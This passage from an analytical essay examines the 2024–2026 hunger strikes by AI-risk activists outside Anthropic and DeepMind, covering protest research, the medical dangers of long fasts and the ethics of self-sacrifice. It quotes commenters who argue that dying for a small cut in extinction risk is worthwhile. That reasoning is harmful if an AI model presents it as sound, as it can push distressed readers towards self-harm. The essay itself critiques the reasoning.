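The larger problem is that the studies covered only big, nationwide American protests. Dickens pointed out that these protests' aims could not have been far outside the Overton window, since so many people joined, and that a protest for a more radical position might be more likely to backfire. The strikers' defenders hoped to bring an idea into the Overton window, and the studies provide little evidence about that effect. The commenter was right to be confident about mass protests and very unsure about hunger strikes. The comment received seven votes of agreement on the EA Forum and none against, so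 outright dismissal of protest may have been less common there than the replies suggested.

LessWrong users also cited research by Social Change Lab, which combined literature reviews, polling, interviews and a cost-effectiveness estimate. The group mostly studied movements with at least 1,000 active participants and deliberately chose unusually influential ones. In its polling on disruptive climate protests in Britain, it found no loss of support for climate action, and weak evidence that 2.6 per cent more of the public became willing to take part in activism.

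That is the most direct evidence here against the worry about the movement's image, but one critic on the EA Forum argued that people may give pollsters the answers they think are expected. The critic withdrew several other objections after the researchers replied, but kept this one and still thought the conclusions were overconfident. The British public also already knew about the climate campaigners' cause. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* notes a debate over whether protest changes attitudes or only amplifies existing preferences. If it only amplifies them, Samin was right to want campaigners to start from existing support.

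In *How effective are protests?*, Ozden calls protest "massively hits-based", meaning that most groups achieve very little while a few transform society. One LessWrong commenter argued similarly that if the strikes went viral, they would do more to reduce extinction risk than most safety researchers do in their entire careers.

Whether a hunger strike is worth trying depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much a failure would harm the movement's image. Suppose a success is worth 100 points. If a failure does 1 point of harm, a strike is worth trying when its chance of success is above about 1 per cent. If a failure does 10 points of harm, the chance has to be above about 9 per cent. Nobody in the debate had good evidence for either the chance of success or the harm from failure.

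### Learning from a first attempt

Another defender agreed that the strikes would probably not stop the companies or cause a major outcry, but saw them as a step towards taking the danger seriously. This commenter argued that most projects fail and that people learn from them what works, and thought the strikes might help others notice when a hunger strike would be useful and prepare the public to expect large sacrifices over AI.

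Samin answered that protest movements already know a great deal about how to grow, train local leaders and choose actions, and that a group can learn from their experience instead of going on hunger strike to see what happens. When someone else asked critics to show solidarity with the strikers, Samin replied that a community that avoids criticising sacrifices will keep making useless ones.

Samin is right that trying something teaches people little if nobody is allowed to say it failed. But the available research covers mass protests much better than lone hunger strikers with an unfamiliar cause, so some questions may have been hard to settle by reading. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field tend not to act without "absolute concrete proof", but requiring that would rule out any new kind of protest.

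Trazzi moved from fasting to a documentary and then to marches, which could mean he learned from the fast. Callender's strike a year later suggests that not everyone drew the same lesson.

### Trazzi's documentary and the end-of-year reckoning

When Trazzi offered to do a retrospective at the end of 2025, Samin suggested that he post some predictions in advance. Trazzi does not seem to have done so, which later made it hard to agree on what would count as success.

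In January 2026, Trazzi released a documentary as a follow-up for Samin. It emphasised press coverage and support from DeepMind employees, though Samin had already doubted that sympathy from employees would change anything. Trazzi's announcement on the EA Forum drew no comments.

Trazzi later gave figures for the film in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. It had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. Contractors' fees were about $13,500, or roughly $5 per hour watched. The average view lasted less than two minutes of a 22-minute film, so most people who clicked on it probably heard little of the argument. The total watch time still equals about 7,000 complete viewings, which is a large audience for a two-man street protest in London.

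Tao Roa Lin, who commented on the funding request, thought the movement was still investing too little in media. Lin wanted people to feel supported in taking significant risks, and wrote that even a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying would make such risks reasonable.

Trazzi considered the film's main achievement to be Hassabis's remark at Davos a couple of weeks after its release. Trazzi had received many comments from friends at DeepMind, and so assumed that people inside the company had watched the film and that it had either put pressure on Hassabis or led the interviewer to ask about a pause. The comments are good evidence that some employees saw it, but Trazzi offered no evidence that Hassabis or the interviewer had. Any journalist covering AI might also have asked the same question.

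## The strikers' health and the ethics of risking one's life

Some critics who doubted the strikes would work also thought the strikers were wrong to risk their health. Defenders replied that the danger was small, or that people are free to take risks with their own lives.

### What a long fast does to the body

When people stop eating, their bodies use up most of their stored sugar within about a day, then burn mainly fat but also break down muscle, including heart muscle. Over several weeks, a hunger striker becomes weak and dizzy and may faint. A shortage of vitamin B1 can cause permanent brain damage, and infections and heart problems can be fatal.

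Eating again after a long fast is also dangerous. Food, especially carbohydrate, makes the body release insulin, which moves phosphate, potassium and magnesium from the blood into the cells. The body is already low on these minerals, and a sudden drop in their blood levels can cause heart failure. Doctors call this refeeding syndrome, and it is why people ending a long fast need medical supervision.

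Prison doctors see hunger strikes often. Tamburello, Edelman and Reeves, in *Hunger Strikes After Restricted Housing Reform*, write that these strikes carry serious health risks and require a lot of medical care. They compared strikes in New Jersey prisons before and after a state law improved conditions for isolated prisoners. Strikes were as frequent after the law, but their average length fell from 28.9 days to 9.7. Reichstadter's 30-day fast was about as long as the average New Jersey strike before the law. But a street protester doesn't have a prison's medical staff and has to arrange his own care.

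The length of a fast is also a poor guide to its danger, because people's health differs. Common Dreams reported that Khalid, a British prisoner with muscular dystrophy, suffered multiple organ failure during a hunger strike. He stopped after the prison's governor agreed to meet him, and Reichstadter wanted something similar from Amodei. But Amodei, unlike a prison governor, was not responsible for the striker's welfare.

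Trazzi acknowledged the health risks on LessWrong, writing that he was monitoring his health, that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help quickly, and that the strikes so far were "relatively safe, though I'm happy to be proven otherwise". Within days he fainted and ended his strike. His precautions worked in that he took the doctors' advice, but he had underestimated how soon he would need it.

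Sheremet got some of his guidance from Reichstadter, another striker. A San Francisco Standard reporter watched Reichstadter coach him on nutrition over a video call. Reichstadter had far more experience of fasting, but neither man was well placed to notice if the other was becoming seriously ill.

Several LessWrong commenters thought the danger was slight. One said the strikers were young men in a rich country, though Reichstadter was 45. Another thought the strikes were clearly worthwhile because the strikers were taking vitamins and drinking water, and so did not seem to be seriously risking their lives. Samin answered that a hunger strike eventually kills people even if they take supplements, and was unsure what Reichstadter would do if Anthropic never gave in. Samin said supporters could give a striker an honourable reason to eat by publicly begging him to stop, though some strikers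 ignore such appeals and die.

Another commenter predicted that all the strikers would stop after 10 to 20 days. All three men survived, as the commenter expected, but only Sheremet's fast fell within that range. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days.

### Samin's case against martyrs

"Our movement does not need martyrs," Samin wrote. Samin argued that the strikers' lives are part of what the movement is trying to save, and that people could help much more if they ate, slept and could think hard.

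Trazzi's later work supports the second reason. After he started eating again, he made a documentary and organised marches that drew far more people than the fast outside DeepMind in London had. He could have done neither if the fast had killed him. But his case doesn't show that the fast was a mistake, since it gave him the subject of the documentary.

Samin had risked a long prison sentence for political reasons and was willing to die for a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but thought that most people who believe they face such a choice are wrong about it. Samin therefore wanted the community to strongly presume that anyone who decides to sacrifice their life has miscalculated, especially if people who share their values disagree about what the sacrifice would achieve.

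This presumption would protect people who are too frightened or isolated to judge well. But the community's judgement may also be biased. People who would rather not make sacrifices have a motive to believe that sacrifices are useless, as Reichstadter had implied when asked about Yudkowsky. A friend who says "don't do this" is more convincing if he can suggest something better to do, and one of the strikers' defenders asked Samin to suggest an alternative. Samin's main suggestions were to study how successful movements work and to ask for government action.

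LessWrong users had worried about martyrs before 2025. Some had proposed a holiday called Vavilov Day, with a communal fast in memory of scientists in besieged Leningrad who starved rather than eat their institute's seed collection. Hamnox liked the idea of fasting together but was wary of "lionizing martyrs", and did not want to become someone "who mistakes the price sacrificed for a value bought". The Leningrad scientists' sacrifice helped save the seeds, but it is much harder to say what a hunger striker's death outside an AI company would achieve.

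### One life against eight billion

One commenter objected to Samin's repeated advice not to risk one's life. "I'm willing to die to prevent human extinction," the commenter wrote. "The math is trivial." The commenter said they would also die to reduce the risk by "a pretty small percentage", because one life counts for little compared with everyone else's.

About eight billion people are alive, and extinction would kill all of them. If one person's death lowers the chance of extinction by one in eight billion, it saves an expected one life, which equals the life lost. By this calculation, any larger reduction makes the death worthwhile. Someone who runs only a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying needs to lower the chance of extinction by just one in eight trillion to break even.

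These thresholds are so low that almost any protest seems to pass. But nobody can measure an effect of one in eight billion, or even be sure whether it is a reduction or an increase. A hunger strike might bring the danger to the public's attention, or it might make people who worry about AI look unhinged. Suppose a strike will either lower or raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is 8,000 expected lives either way:

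| Chance that the strike helps | Chance that it does harm | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 160 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 49% | 51% | −160 |

Changing a guess by two percentage points turns an estimate of 160 lives saved into one of 160 lives lost. The striker's own life hardly affects the result. It depends mainly on whether the strike is more likely to help than to harm, which the calculation cannot determine.

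It also leaves out what the striker would have done by staying alive, which relates to Samin's point about living people contributing more. If decades of ordinary work would have lowered the risk by three in eight billion, dying has to lower it by four in eight billion to break even, because the striker gives up three expected lives plus their own.

A defender could reply that nobody can measure a safety researcher's effect on extinction risk either, and nobody tells researchers to stay at home. That is a fair point about uncertainty in general, but the less sure people are about their effect, the more valuable it is to be able to change course. A striker who has died can't do that, whereas a researcher can start another project after finding out that one was useless.

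Samin and the commenter disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. They mostly agreed about the calculation, and Samin was frustrated because the strikers had had time to do it carefully and, in Samin's view, had got it wrong. The commenter was defending a principle Samin had never denied, that a person may sometimes risk their life for a cause. The commenter thought it would be reasonable even to say, "I will literally sacrifice my life if you don't make this change."

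### A rule against sacrificing oneself

The same commenter thought that important moral rules forbid risking other people's lives without their agreement, but that these rules mostly don't apply when people risk only their own. The commenter noted that medical ethics often treats researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case.

Another participant wanted a moral rule, though not a law, against sacrificing one's own life. The rule would be deontological, meaning that people should follow it even when they calculate that they should break it. The participant argued that such rules are useful where people's calculations have been consistently biased, and that enough people have martyred themselves uselessly to justify this one. The rule against killing has exceptions, such as war, but the participant thought there should be none for politics, because people are especially bad at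 weighing risks and rewards there.

*Ethical Injunctions*, an older LessWrong essay about self-deception, gives a similar reason for having firm rules. It calls an ethical injunction "a rule that guards you from your own cleverness", since a gamble may pay off several times before an unforeseen disaster wipes out all the gains. The argument applies well to self-sacrifice, because a clever person can always find a one-in-eight-billion effect to justify it.

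The participant also feared that people who were already suicidal would use AI risk to justify dying instead of getting help. This is the strongest reason for the rule. The eight-billion-lives calculation is dangerous for someone in distress because it seems to prove that their death would be worth more than their life, and it relies only on a guess that nobody can check.

A rule against dying for a cause would not have forbidden the London strike, since Trazzi stopped when he fainted and Sheremet had set a limit of three weeks. Under that rule, Reichstadter, who planned to go on indefinitely, would have had to set a limit too. The argument from freedom is not really an objection to the rule, because people can be free to do something unwise. Samin had also said that people should be allowed to risk their lives for a large benefit.

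To show that a sacrifice can work, someone quoted the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen's account of the Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc. In 1963 South Vietnam's government, led by the Catholic president Ngo Dinh Diem, was oppressing the country's Buddhist majority. Its forces killed nine unarmed people protesting a ban on the Buddhist flag. Buddhist leaders tried petitions, street fasts and protests without success. In June, Quang Duc ended his life in public, and photographs of his death appeared on front pages around the world. The United States withdrew its support for Diem and a few months later backed a coup in which he died. The new government ended the anti-Buddhist policies.

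Quang Duc's case differs from the 2025 strikes. Buddhists were the majority in South Vietnam, and Diem depended on an American government that could abandon him. Quang Duc also had the considered support of his community, and Nielsen stresses that he was neither depressed nor isolated. He would therefore have passed Samin's test, while the hunger strikers had many critics among people who shared their fears about AI.

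Nielsen warned against venerating such acts. The sociologist Michael Biggs identified more than 500 similar protests over the next four decades, most or all of them apparently inspired in part by Quang Duc. Nielsen wrote that many of these seemed "pointless, even evil". More than 200 people in India, for example, were protesting against a plan to reserve university places for lower castes. Nielsen suspected that many of them lacked meaning in their lives and mistook a grand gesture for it. The participant who wanted the rule thanked the person who had quoted Nielsen for including the bad examples, but did not change position much.

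### Whether others would follow

The EA Forum commenter who reported the post about Reichstadter to the moderators had a similar fear. The commenter argued that a fast with almost no benefits should be judged by its harms, which included encouraging others to hurt themselves for the same attention. The commenter therefore thought the post should be less visible.

The moderators do not seem to have replied publicly, and other readers went on discussing the post. The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* page mostly records warnings and bans for rudeness, trolling and fake accounts, and reminders to be kind. Removing the post would have kept few people from hearing about the fast, since Reichstadter had announced it on X and newspapers were covering it. But readers who already believe that AI may kill everyone are probably more likely than the average newspaper reader to copy a hunger striker.

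Trazzi hoped for the outcome this commenter feared. He had predicted further strikes in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*. Remmelt wrote, "This may become a trend," and added health advice for anyone considering a fast.

Both sides were right that people would copy the strikers. Trazzi said he would not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then flew in to join Trazzi. In San Francisco, the activist Phoebe Thomas Sorgen told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. She was 71 and had become worried about AI only about three months earlier, after meeting Reichstadter and other activists. A long fast would probably be more dangerous for her than for Trazzi, who fainted within a week at 29. A striker cannot choose how healthy his imitators are, so his freedom to risk his own life does not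 fully settle whether he should invite imitation.

### Elliot Callender's strike

Callender's strike, which began outside Anthropic in November 2026, had much more detailed conditions for stopping than the 2025 strikes did. Samin had complained that it was "not very clear" what would end those. That was true of Reichstadter, who gave reporters several different answers, but less true of Sheremet.

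TechSpot lists Callender's eight conditions for ending the hunger strike, four of which require a company or government to act. Callender would stop if Anthropic put the "AI might kill everyone" warning on its products, or if it halted all its AI development and funded lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if a treaty halting AI development was ratified, or if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt self-improving AI in the United States. The warning would require the least of Anthropic, which had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity.

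The other four conditions would let Callender stop without winning anything:

- Callender decides that other work, such as finding ways to improve human cognition, would be a better use of time.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- Callender's health falls below limits that Callender has set.

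Naming a health limit in advance answers most of Samin's complaint, because the striker doesn't have to decide what counts as too dangerous while hungry and under pressure to continue. But Anthropic then knows it can wait for the fast to end, which was also the weakness of Trazzi's strike according to the empty-threat argument. Callender seems to have accepted less leverage in exchange for more safety.

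Callender has not said in the press coverage what the health limits are, so outsiders can't tell whether they are cautious. It is also unclear whether anyone else will enforce them. Trazzi stopped because two doctors told him to, and it is safer to rely on a doctor's judgement than on that of someone who has not eaten for weeks.

Ferreira (2026) reported in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that Callender thinks having to fast for 40 days or more would bring Anthropic bad publicity. That would be longer than any of the 2025 strikes and extremely dangerous. One of the ten prisoners who died in the Irish republican hunger strike of 1981 had fasted for 46 days. If Anthropic agrees to the warning, Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

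Other people have joined for shorter periods. Callender said that a second protester, Sky Parker, had begun a planned four-day fast. Davis reported that several more people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Skipping one meal together is a much safer way to show support than starting another open-ended fast.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. Pho counted 2 December as the tenth day of Callender's fast, and by 5 December there was no report that it had ended.
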